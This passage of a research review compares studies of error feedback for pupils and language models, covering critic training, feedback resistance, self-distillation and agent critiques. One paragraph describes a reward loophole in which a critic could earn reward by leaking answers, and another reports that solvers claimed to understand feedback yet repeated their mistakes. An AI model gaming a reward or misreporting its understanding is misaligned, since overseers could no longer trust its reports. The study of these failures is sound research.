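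This does not isolate the value of the diagnosis, because the teachers also chose the strategy and its purpose. A random strategy could ruin a reply even if the error type were right. The raters also judged the replies, not what pupils learned from them, and the experiment by Asher and colleagues shows that the two can differ. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that models now come close to expert tutors in the quality of their responses to mistakes, but it did not measure what pupils learned either.

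Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) varied the diagnosis more directly in *MisconceptDialogue*. They gave small open models, acting as tutors, either the student's actual misconception, a different misconception of the same broad type, or no diagnosis. GPT-5-mini played the student and then attempted a new problem. It succeeded in 76.6% of cases when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 80.8% when the diagnosis was wrong and 78.5% when there was none. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points.

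Diagnosis may still be useful. The tutors may have ignored what the researchers told them, or the simulated student may have given up its misconception after any competent tutoring, although it rarely solved the new problem without tutoring (6.6%). Lee and colleagues list both possibilities but could not tell them apart. A real pupil might be much less willing to abandon a misconception that nobody has addressed.

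Their other results show that these models were far from supplying a good diagnosis themselves. The best model picked the right misconception from a list of 55 only 54.5% of the time. Mistral-7B was the best at telling correct from incorrect answers in a mixed dataset but the worst at naming the misconception, so skill at detecting errors is a poor guide to skill at diagnosing them.

### When a diagnosis adds to the correct method

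Reteaching always involves some diagnosis, because the tutor has to decide which method to teach again. This decision was easy in the algebra and fencing experiments, where the pupil had just failed at a particular kind of problem and the researchers had a lesson for it. But the teacher of the boy who wrote down his carry digits would have retaught word problems, and even a clear lesson on those would not have fixed his addition. A diagnosis can help far more when it redirects the lesson to another skill than when it adds detail to a lesson the pupil would get anyway.

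The experiments give little reason to think that also explaining the error helps much once the tutor has chosen the right lesson, at least for short procedures. A learner who can see both her own attempt and the correct version may spot the difference herself, and an explanation is more useful when she can't. Nicolson's results are tentative evidence for this, since the children who gained most had started with low scores. Explaining the error might also matter more when a learner misunderstands a concept, because she can follow the correct procedure and still hold the wrong idea. But Sleeman and colleagues explicitly excluded such cases from their conclusion, and neither Nicolson nor Asher and colleagues tested them.

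The value of an explanation also depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right. PIXIE described the suspected method to the pupil and asked whether she had used it. If she said no, or if her answer matched no known faulty rule, the program retaught the correct method. The original version also retaught the method when several faulty rules fitted, because Moore and Sleeman thought it better to leave an error unexplained than to explain one the pupil had not made.

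## Critic models that judge correctly but do not improve the answer

A critic model that finds an error also has to give advice the solver can use, but developers often grade critics only on their verdicts, meaning how often they accept right solutions and reject wrong ones. More accurate verdicts do not guarantee better advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics whose verdicts became much more accurate while the solver's answers hardly changed.

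### Better verdicts, almost the same answers

Tang and colleagues tested their solvers on AIME25, the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The weaker solver was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. To make its critic, they had a larger model critique solutions to other problems, giving a chain of reasoning, a verdict and suggestions for refinement. They discarded critiques with wrong verdicts and fine-tuned a copy of the solver on the roughly 10,000 they kept.

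In the test, the critic judged each solution, and the solver revised the ones the critic rejected. Tang and colleagues also ran the test with a stronger solver, R1-14B, a small model related to DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before it answers.

| Solver | Critic | Correct verdicts | Solver's score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The solver itself | 51.8% | 14.5% |
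| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuned copy | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-14B | None | – | 49.2% |
| R1-14B | The solver itself | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-14B | Fine-tuned copy | 78.9% | 51.4% |

For Qwen, fine-tuning raised the critic's accuracy by almost 29 points but the solver's score by half a point. For R1-14B, the solver did slightly worse with the more accurate critic but still better than with no critic, so the more accurate feedback would have helped less without doing harm. Even that slight disadvantage is doubtful, because the paper's main results show the reverse order, with R1-14B scoring 50.0% when it criticised itself and 51.3% with the fine-tuned critic.

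The jump in verdict accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks. Qwen solved only about 14% of these problems. If the critic judged a representative sample of Qwen's solutions, it could have scored about 86% by rejecting every solution.

The paper also tested the critic's verdicts as a filter. The solver wrote 64 solutions to each problem, the critic discarded those it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer became the final one. Filtering with Qwen's fine-tuned critic raised the result only from 23.3% to 23.4% on the 2025 problems, but from 16.6% to 23.9% on the 2024 problems. The verdicts therefore had some value, and a critic can be worth using as a filter even if nobody reads its advice.

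Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that critics often reached the right verdict through flawed or shallow reasoning. The critiques typically located the error but gave no specific way to fix it. They made vague suggestions or restated what the problem asked for, like a teacher who circles the units column and writes "remember to subtract carefully". This plausibly explains why the solver gained so little, but Tang and colleagues do not report how many critiques were vague, and the experiment did not vary how specific the advice was. Qwen may have been unable to solve most of these problems whatever the critic wrote.

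### Rewarding a critic for the solver's success

Tang and colleagues then changed how they trained the critic and left the solver alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes many critiques and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A critique earned *V* + λ*R*:

- *V*, the verdict reward, is 1 if the critic judged the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.
- *R*, the refinement reward, is the share of the solver's new attempts that succeed after it reads the critique. It counts only when the original solution was wrong and the critic rejected it.
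- λ sets how much the refinement reward matters.

The solver made eight new attempts per critique. Suppose two critiques both correctly reject a wrong solution, and the solver then succeeds on three of the eight attempts after one critique and on one of the eight after the other. The rewards are 1.375 and 1.125 when λ = 1, but both are 1 when λ = 0, regardless of how much each critique helped the solver.

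The training method compares eight critiques of the same solution and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight correctly reject the solution, they earn the same verdict reward, so the critic learns nothing from it. The refinement reward can still differ between them, because it depends on how well this particular solver used each critique to revise its answer.

New attempts take a lot of compute, so the critic first trained for 600 steps on the verdict reward alone and then for 300 steps on both rewards. For Qwen, the solver's score on AIME25 rose from 18.5% after the first 600 steps to 21.2% after the next 300. To check whether some of that rise came from longer training, Tang and colleagues continued training another copy on the verdict reward alone.

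| Training of Qwen's critic | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

On AIME25, longer training accounts for 1.1 of the 2.7 points, leaving 1.6 for the refinement reward. Training with this reward also beat the equal-training control by 1.3 points on the 2024 problems and 2.1 on OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems. The gains are small but appear on all three benchmarks.

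The verdict reward alone added 3.5 points on AIME25, more than the refinement reward did, so training a critic to judge correctly may sometimes improve its advice. The fine-tuned critic had imitated another model's critiques, whereas reinforcement learning left it to find reasoning that led to correct verdicts. Over the whole of this training, its outputs grew from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 3,500, and the longer reasoning may have improved its advice. The critic may also have become less likely to reject Qwen's few correct solutions, which would have given the solver fewer chances to spoil them.

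For the stronger solver, the refinement reward added little. The score rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME25, but fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME24 and stayed about the same on OlympiadBench. Tang and colleagues did not run the equal-training control for this solver, so even the AIME25 gain may come from longer training. Specific advice may help a strong solver less because the solver can often fix the error itself once it knows that something is wrong.

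The refinement reward also has a loophole, because a critic is rewarded for any message that leads to the right answer, including one that contains the answer. Tang and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning data to remove critiques that revealed solutions, but the reward formula does not penalize revealing them later. A critic that solved the problem itself and passed on the key steps could receive as high a reward as one that worked out where the solver had gone wrong.

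Leaked answers probably don't explain everything, because the trained critic also got better at finding errors. On ProcessBench, a test of identifying the first wrong step in a solution, the untrained Qwen model averaged 49.7 and the final critic averaged 68.0, although it was trained without labels for individual steps. However, ProcessBench does not measure whether the critic can identify why the solver made the error.

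### Accuracy, completeness and a stated fix

Reinforcement learning changed everything about the critiques at once, so we can't tell from it which property made them more useful. Cen and colleagues came closest to testing this in a video-captioning experiment, where they damaged human critiques in one way at a time. They made one version without the fixes, one with false points, and one with missing points. They used these critiques to train the captioning model, not to guide a second attempt.

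A language model created the inaccurate version by adding one false detail to each critique or replacing a true detail with a false one. It created the incomplete version by deleting one correction. The researchers tested each trained model on writing captions and on recognising which of two captions was better, where guessing gives 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Recognised the better caption |
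|---|---|---|
| Full critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Before the final human check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| One correction missing | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| One false point | 12.1 | 47.1% |

All three kinds of damage lowered the caption scores a lot. Adding a single false point did slightly more harm than removing every fix, which suggests that accuracy matters more than constructiveness. But the amounts of damage were not comparable, and the scores of the three damaged versions differ by only 1.3 points.

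The incomplete version also contains some false statements, because any critique that made only one point became a statement that the caption needed no edits. A cleaner experiment would have used only critiques with several points, so that deleting a point always left a true statement.

The row for critiques before the final check covers critiques that trained annotators had written but a reviewer had not yet corrected. Their ordinary mistakes and omissions lowered the score by 3.4 points, compared with 4.8 points for deliberately removing the fixes.

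Asking a model for constructive feedback was not enough to get it. Cen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro watch the videos and write critiques with "specific, actionable suggestions". A captioning model trained on these critiques scored 12.7, about the same as one trained on the deliberately damaged human critiques. Training on critiques that Gemini invented without seeing the video gave a score of 10.9.

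### When the feedback writer knows the answer

Better critiques may help only up to a point, because the solver may fail to use even good ones. Jiang and colleagues propose this explanation in *Feedback Friction*. Their feedback writer could see the correct answer, whereas a critic like RefCritic has to work it out itself.

The solver was tested with three levels of feedback. At the lowest level, it learned only that its answer was wrong. At the middle level, the same model saw the correct answer and wrote feedback on its own attempt. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 mini, chosen for its skill at giving feedback, wrote the feedback. The solver could see all its previous attempts and the feedback on them.

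More detailed feedback helped substantially. With feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME after ten rounds, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that it was wrong. For the smaller Llama 4 Scout, the difference was 33.3 points, or ten of the 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three Llama models scored 6.6 to 13.1 points higher with detailed feedback than when told only that they were wrong.

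Even so, the solvers did not make full use of the feedback, and most of their improvement came within the first two to four rounds. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each solver would have reached if it had used all the feedback successfully. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below that estimate on the AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. These models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, both with and without extended reasoning.

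To find out why, Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the remaining errors of the two versions of Claude by cause. On two samples of general knowledge questions, MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, o4-mini attributed 63–72% of the errors to the solver and 25–31% to poor feedback. It attributed at least 86% of the errors on GPQA and all of those on the AIME to the solver. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

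That agreement leaves open what counts as good feedback. In one of the paper's examples of a solver resisting feedback, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout, the solver, answered wheat. GPT-4.1 mini replied that Scout had fixed on a well-known crop and should review the historical timeline to find the cereal that breeders had targeted first. Scout answered wheat again.

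Jiang and colleagues count this as the solver's failure, but Scout had no timeline to consult, and the reply did not supply the missing fact. The reply was not constructive by the standard that Cen and colleagues apply to critiques. The feedback writer could hardly have done better, because the experiment's rules forbade revealing the answer, and on a factual question the missing fact often is the answer. Some of the "resistance" on knowledge questions may therefore be mismatched feedback. The AIME results are better evidence that the solver is at fault, because feedback on a mathematical problem can explain the method and withhold only the final number.

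### Causes that Jiang and colleagues ruled out, and one they did not

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they tested whether Llama 3.3 improved less on questions about popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested this because a model might be less likely to change its answers about subjects that appeared often in its training data.

Longer problems did not produce more resistance either. Llama 4 Scout started out worse at multiplying six-digit numbers than five-digit numbers, but it improved more on the six-digit problems.

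Difficulty also does not fully explain which questions stayed unsolved. Jiang and colleagues compared the questions that three Llama models still got wrong after feedback. Only 2 of the 29 GPQA questions were missed by all three models, compared with 5 of the 14 AIME questions. Whether feedback worked therefore depended on the solver as well as the problem, although the feedback also differed because it addressed each solver's own mistakes.

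Jiang and colleagues originally ruled out overconfidence, but in the version published at NeurIPS they report that confident answers are more resistant to correction. The result depends on how one measures confidence. The average probability that a solver gave to the words of its first answer predicted improvement poorly. Semantic entropy predicted it better. To calculate semantic entropy, the researchers had the solver answer 50 times and grouped the responses by final answer. If the groups have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, which is zero when all 50 answers agree and grows as they spread out.

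Feedback fixed almost none of the errors where entropy was near zero, and between 40% and 80% of them at higher entropy. Low entropy is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does little to explain why feedback fails. The solver gave these 50 answers after reading the feedback, so low entropy on a wrong answer means that it kept repeating an answer the feedback had just marked wrong, which is close to a description of resistance. A solver whose answers vary also has more chances to hit the right one over ten rounds, whether or not it has learned anything from the feedback.

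Asking a solver whether it understood the feedback does not show whether it will correct its answer. More than 95% of the time, models replied that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time they replied that they would update their beliefs, but they then made the same mistakes.

### The message or the recipient

Some of these failures are clearly due to the solver. GPQA questions have four options, so even a solver with no knowledge of science could use the bare message to get every question right by its fourth attempt, by crossing off each rejected option. Llama 4 Maverick had ten attempts and a record of its rejected answers, but it reached only about 86% with the bare message. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

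Jiang and colleagues forced two Llama models to use feedback about wrong answers by having them generate 25 answers in each round and discarding any that had already failed. This improved scores more than just making the answers more random did, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

In other cases the solver could not make the correction. One task was to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback showed the intermediate products and left out only the final addition, yet no solver scored above 20%. Jiang and colleagues note that the feedback on this task was imperfect, but a solver that cannot add reliably in base 16 would fail even with perfect feedback.

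The critic's message also affects whether the solver improves. Tang and colleagues kept the solver's weights fixed while training their critic, so the rise from 14.5% to 21.2% came entirely from the critic. This shows that better messages could help Qwen, but not how much of the remaining failure an ideal message would remove. A useful test would give the same solver a vague critique, a specific repair and a complete worked solution. If the solver succeeded only with the repair, that would suggest the message had been the problem. Failure even with the worked solution would suggest that the solver could not use the help.

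### The same feedback for a large and a small model

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each. In one example, the error removed the condition that limited a delete command to inactive accounts, so the command deleted every account.

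Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then tried to improve the answers. They received no feedback, a message that the answer was wrong, a description of the problem, or an explanation of how to fix it. They revised the answers even when they received no feedback, which controls for the benefit of another try.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
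|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two less detailed messages on a smaller sample, so differences of about a point mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. Adding an explanation of the fix to a description of the problem gained another 15 points for the small model. It gained only about 3 for the large model, for which the description alone was nearly enough. This fits the results of Tang and colleagues, whose refinement reward helped the weaker solver more consistently. Even when the message contained the repair, the small model still failed on about a fifth of the answers, probably not because of the message.

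The experiment probably makes correction look easier than it usually is. Another model planted the errors, so the solvers had no faulty method or false belief of their own that would lead them to repeat a mistake after it was fixed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. They excluded matters of taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. With the user's feedback, the large model resolved 89% of the cases, compared with 70% without it, and the small model resolved 53%, compared with 26%.

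The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. A judge model rated whether each revision addressed the user's complaint, and only one of the two revisions had been written with access to that complaint. Users can also be wrong, so addressing a complaint does not always make an answer correct. Agreement between the judge and human annotators was also weak for the real conversations, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

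The feedback would have looked useless if the revisions had been judged differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the revisions made with and without feedback and asked which was better, but did not tell it what the error was. Among cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose the large model's fixed answer 55% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time in the real conversations.

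Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to errors that the judge could not detect either. Without feedback, the large model made relatively more changes to style, which the judge could detect and seems to have favored. Some of the judge's choices may have been right, since the human annotators could not be sure that a revision had introduced no new mistakes. But a developer who relied on such a judge could discard feedback that worked. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the solver's answers against known solutions, so errors missed by a judge cannot explain why their more accurate critic helped so little.

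## Training on a correct solution that does not follow the model's own reasoning

Tang and colleagues used a solver's results to train a critic, but developers more often use feedback to train the solver itself. A model can solve the same problem correctly in many ways, so training it on someone else's solution can push it away from steps it got right, even if that solution is correct and complete.

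### How self-distillation works

*Self-distillation* trains a model to answer without a hint as it would answer with the hint in view. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method in mathematics, describe it as a loop:

1. The solver gets a problem and writes an attempt.
2. A copy of the same model, the teacher, gets the problem and a hint, usually a correct solution. It writes nothing. It goes through the solver's attempt and calculates, at each position, how likely every possible next token is, given the hint and the attempt so far.
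3. The training program compares these probabilities with the solver's own and adjusts the solver's weights to bring the two closer.

In the standard version the teacher's weights stay fixed. After training, the solver works without hints.

Self-distillation is appealing because it gives each token its own signal and doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. Reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward gives the whole attempt one score, so it penalises the sound steps before an error as much as the error itself.

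The signal for the token *y*ₜ, which the solver wrote at position *t*, is

*A*ₜ = log *p*(*y*ₜ | problem, hint, earlier tokens) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | problem, earlier tokens).

Training reinforces a token if the hint makes it more likely and suppresses it if the hint makes it less likely.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) includes the problem of counting the solutions to 2*x* + 3*y* = 763. The solver begins by expressing *x* in terms of *y*, which is a correct first step. The reference solution begins by checking the greatest common divisor of 2 and 3. If the solver gives the first token of its step a probability of 0.8, and the teacher, which has the reference solution in its context, gives it 0.2, the training signal is log 0.2 − log 0.8 ≈ −1.39. Training then makes a correct token less likely.

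Many versions compare the probabilities of all possible tokens, not only the one the solver wrote, but the direction of the push stays the same. Robert and Qader show that the push on each token is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the solver's, which here is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

### A reference solution against a critique of the solver's own steps

Kara and Ersoy trained the open model Qwen3-1.7B with a right-or-wrong reward, with self-distillation using a reference solution as the hint, and with self-distillation using a critique as the hint. The critique came from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which saw both the reference solution and the solver's attempt. QwQ-32B copied the solver's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one in the solver's notation, and finished the solution from there. Both hints contained a full solution, but only the critique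 followed the solver's route.

The training set had 282 problems that the solver got right in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts. The test set had another 30 such problems, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer right | At least one of 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
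| Critique of the solver's steps | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique's lead of 5.27 points in average accuracy is 19 more correct attempts out of 360. Its lead in the second column is 17 problems against 13. Kara and Ersoy also saved the model every ten training steps and, for each measure, reported the saved version that scored best on the same 30 problems. This inflates every method's scores, and the figures in one row can come from different versions of the model. For example, the reference solution's average accuracy comes from step 40 and its other two scores from step 60.

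These results do not show that training with the reference solution harmed the solver. It scored almost 11 points higher than training with the plain reward, and Kara and Ersoy list no score for the untrained solver to compare against. They chose hard problems because they expected self-distillation to do well on them, whereas a solver trained with the reward method learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail.

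Unlike the reference solution, the critique both followed the solver's wording and pointed out the first error, so the accuracy scores can't show which of these differences helped.

### Why a correct solution pushes against correct steps

Kara and Ersoy looked for the reason in plots of the signal along individual attempts. With the critique, the values were positive throughout an attempt with no errors. In an attempt with one wrong step, they were positive before the error and fell sharply after it. With the reference solution, the values were negative almost everywhere in the error-free attempt and throughout the attempt with the wrong step.

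Their explanation is that the reference solution uses different steps, notation and phrasing from the model's own, and the teacher assigns higher probability to text that resembles the reference. The signal then penalises a step both for being wrong and for being worded differently, without distinguishing between the two.

The critique probably gets better results because it copies from the solver's solution. Language models tend to repeat text that appears earlier in their input, so a teacher whose input contains the solver's own step gives that step a high probability. Kara and Ersoy saw this when they varied what the critic copied. The signal on correct steps turned negative when the critic only said that a correct solution was correct, without reproducing it. When the critic copied the wrong step too and then corrected it, the signal was overwhelmingly positive, so training would have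 reinforced the error.

When the true statement "This step is correct" was used as a hint in self-distillation, it counted against the step, though a pupil would take it as encouragement. This finding also weakens the claim that the critique rewards correct reasoning, because a positive value shows only that the teacher had the text available to copy.

Two examples in the paper show the problem. In the first, the question about 2*x* + 3*y* = 763 does not require *x* and *y* to be non-negative, so the solver correctly answered that there are infinitely many integer solutions. The reference solution counts only non-negative solutions and gets 127. The critic followed it and marked one of the solver's steps as an error. In the second, the solver found the right function but did not validly prove that it was the only one. The critic was instructed to flag missing justifications, but it marked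 every step correct and copied the bad argument. Training would then reinforce that argument.

The plots also don't include a teacher without a hint for comparison. Kara and Ersoy had the teacher, but not the solver, reason at length before answering, so the two would have assigned different probabilities even without a reference solution.

### The signal at known errors

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, compared the signal just after the first error in a failed attempt with the signal after sound sentences earlier in the same attempt. To locate the errors, one model marked wrong sentences in failed attempts at logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and two judge models had to agree. The table gives the difference in standard deviations for Qwen3-1.7B. A negative number means that the hint discouraged the solver's text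 more after the error than after the earlier sound sentences, as a useful correction should.

| Hint | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Critique by the solver | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Giving the teacher the reference solution hardly changed the probabilities it assigned at the solver's errors, and on the harder mathematics doing so slightly raised the probability of the solver's text after them. The teacher did not lack information, since the critics had seen the same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding the error requires comparing the attempt with the solution, which a teacher that only calculates next-token probabilities never does. Writing a critique forces the comparison, although the small model did it badly. In one case it quoted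 fragments of its final answer as errors and then called each one correct.

This objection differs from Kara and Ersoy's, because a reference solution rewritten in the solver's notation would still not show where the solver went wrong. These measurements also do not confirm that reference solutions suppress correct steps in general. To isolate the effect of a hint's content, the researchers subtracted the signal produced by a solution to a different problem. If any solution-like text lowers the probability of correct steps, the subtraction removes that effect.

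The measurements support the copying explanation. The critiques quoted a few words at each error and gave a reason they were wrong. On the logic puzzles, quotes without reasons produced a much weaker correction (−0.16). With a larger teacher, they made the solver's mistaken continuation more likely (+0.21), but adding the reasons back brought the value to −0.79.

However, a better signal at the errors did not lead to better training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. Adding a signal from critiques to the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while adding one from the reference solution raised it by 5.8. Using both raised accuracy 3.9 points more than using the reference solution alone, so the model seems to learn partly different things from the two signals. The experiment was small, but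 it suggests that a reference solution can help for reasons unrelated to correcting errors.

### Gains without the solution

One such reason is that the teacher and solver reason differently. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Kara and Ersoy followed the usual set-up, in which the teacher has thinking mode on and the solver has it off. The solver might therefore be learning to think at length, whatever the hint contains.

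Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this by training solvers with teachers that saw only the problem. After 100 training steps, and with thinking mode off, these solvers outperformed those whose teachers had seen the solution by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the difference was 1.4 points, which could be chance.

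*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a third kind of teacher, which saw the solution to a different problem. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking mode off. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Teacher thinking | Teacher not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Its correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
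| Nothing | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode. The correct solution reduced the improvement by 11.5 points, and so did a solution to an unrelated problem. This fits poorly with Kara and Ersoy's explanation, because the unrelated solution offers no competing derivation. The loss may come from seeing any finished solution.

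The trained solvers had also learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off. They often did so and then wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, although no such block was open. In the most extreme case, 69.9% of outputs contained this stray marker.

These results make it doubtful that the reference solution caused the 11-point lead over plain reward in Kara and Ersoy's experiment. Kara and Ersoy tested their solver with thinking mode on. In that mode, Adhinarta and colleagues found gains of up to 7.4 points for the same small model, whichever solution the teacher was given and even when it was given none. The critique's lead over the reference solution is harder to explain this way, since both teachers used thinking mode. But a teacher given no hint might have done as well as the one given the critique, and Kara and Ersoy did not test this.

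Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the teacher could use the solution, and it clearly could when solving problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems it had failed in all 12 screening attempts rose from 0% to 58.6% when it was given the solution, although many of the successful answers relied on the solution instead of giving a complete derivation. The teacher could also continue from a solver's error to a correct answer more often. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked teachers with the solution whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, they caught only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. The two larger models caught fewer than they did without the solution. A teacher can evidently reach the right answer from a flawed attempt by solving the problem again, without identifying the error.

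### When the solution makes the solver worse

So far, using the reference solution has mostly helped less than an alternative. In several experiments, solvers were worse after training than before, especially those that reason at length. Robert and Qader report that, in work by Kaur and colleagues, showing the teacher a full solution lowered the accuracy of such models by up to 17% in relative terms. The same information helped models tuned to follow instructions without long reasoning. It also helped most when the solver was limited to short answers, and the effect reversed as the length limit increased.

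A likely cause is that the teacher can see the solution, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model uses when it starts to check its work or try another approach. Training then suppresses these words in the solver, even where one of them may be the correct next token, since the solver cannot see the solution and still needs them.

Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, tried to separate this change in style from the information about correctness. When they trained Qwen3-4B toward a teacher with a correct solution, its answers became shorter and its accuracy rose on the training problems but not on the tests. They then used two teachers, one with a correct solution and one with an incorrect attempt, and defined the signal as half the difference between the two log probabilities:

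*A*ₜ = ½ [log *p*₊(*y*ₜ) − log *p*₋(*y*ₜ)].

If both teachers lower the probability of "wait" from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal for that word is zero, whereas the ordinary signal would be −1.39. A wrong equation still gets a negative signal if the teacher with the correct solution gives it a lower probability than the other teacher does. Training with this signal improved accuracy on the training problems and the tests, and the answers did not get shorter.

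Qiu and Agarwal give the strongest evidence that the content of a solution can help. They ran both the solver and the teacher in thinking mode. Without the solution, the teacher is identical to the solver and teaches it nothing, so any change must come from the solution. Standard self-distillation left the three Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their untrained scores after 100 steps. A variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. Purified OPSD estimates what the teacher would predict from the solution without the problem, and discounts that part of the training signal. The same correct solutions therefore made the models worse or better depending on how the method filtered the signal.

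Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, compared how much a hint helped the teacher with how much it helped the solver. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 725 competition problems and eight attempts at each. It solved 76.4% of them unaided, 95.9% when shown the full solution and 99.4% when shown a plan of the solution. But solvers trained with either hint scored 56% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 66% for the baseline. Some of their answers referred to "the given solution" when they had not been given one.

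This difference is only about three problems out of 30. In the same paper's main experiment, a solver trained with example solutions scored the same as the untrained model on this test, so the harm was not consistent. The result for plans still matters because Robert and Qader rank plans as safer hints than full solutions. By their criterion, a hint helps only if the solver could reconstruct it unaided, but they admit that the evidence only partly supports their ranking.

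Du and colleagues had more success when they fitted the hint to each attempt. They divided a solution into steps, checked which ones the solver had already reached, and showed the teacher only those and the steps that followed directly from them. After three passes through the training problems, solvers averaged 68.9% on three competitions, compared with 62.2% when the teacher saw all the steps. This result agrees with Kara and Ersoy's view that the hint should follow the solver's progress, and the method does not depend on copying the solver's words.

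Some damage appears only on new problems. A related method, SDPO, gives the teacher another successful attempt by the same solver and, for coding problems, messages from failed tests. Adhinarta and colleagues point out that SDPO's reported coding gains were measured on problems also used in training. When they separated the training and test problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by 23.1 points but lowered its score on new ones by 2.5, while training on the plain reward raised the score on new problems by 3.7. The gap was larger for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which lost 9.9 points with SDPO and gained 2.6 with the reward.

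The same thing happened when Qwen3-8B was trained with SDPO on any one of four sciences. Its score improved in that science, but its average score on the other subjects fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the drop, because the hints in these experiments were the solver's own successful attempts. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the solver wrote fewer distinct programs for each coding problem after SDPO, which suggests that it had memorised solutions to the training problems.

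### Training the solver to write the critique

In all of these experiments, the solver learned from a teacher's reaction to a hint. Developers can also fine-tune a solver to write the critique. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* with agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. The agents handled customer requests for a simulated airline and retailer, or shopped in a simulated online store. A larger model reviewed each step with access to information such as the correct actions. For every mistake, it wrote an explanation and a corrected action.

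Zeng and colleagues trained four solvers on different parts of this feedback. Averaging their results over the four solvers and two kinds of task gives the following success rates:

| Training on each mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8% |
| Corrected action, mistake removed | 51.2% |
| Corrected action, mistake left in view | 52.5% |
| Critique only | 57.4% |
| Critique and corrected action | 59.5% |

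Solvers trained on critiques and corrected actions outperformed solvers trained on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of solver and task. Much of the average advantage comes from one small model's 27-point lead on the online store task, but the other seven leads still average more than 5 points. Solvers trained only to explain their mistakes also acted better than solvers trained only on the right action, even though the test required no explanations.

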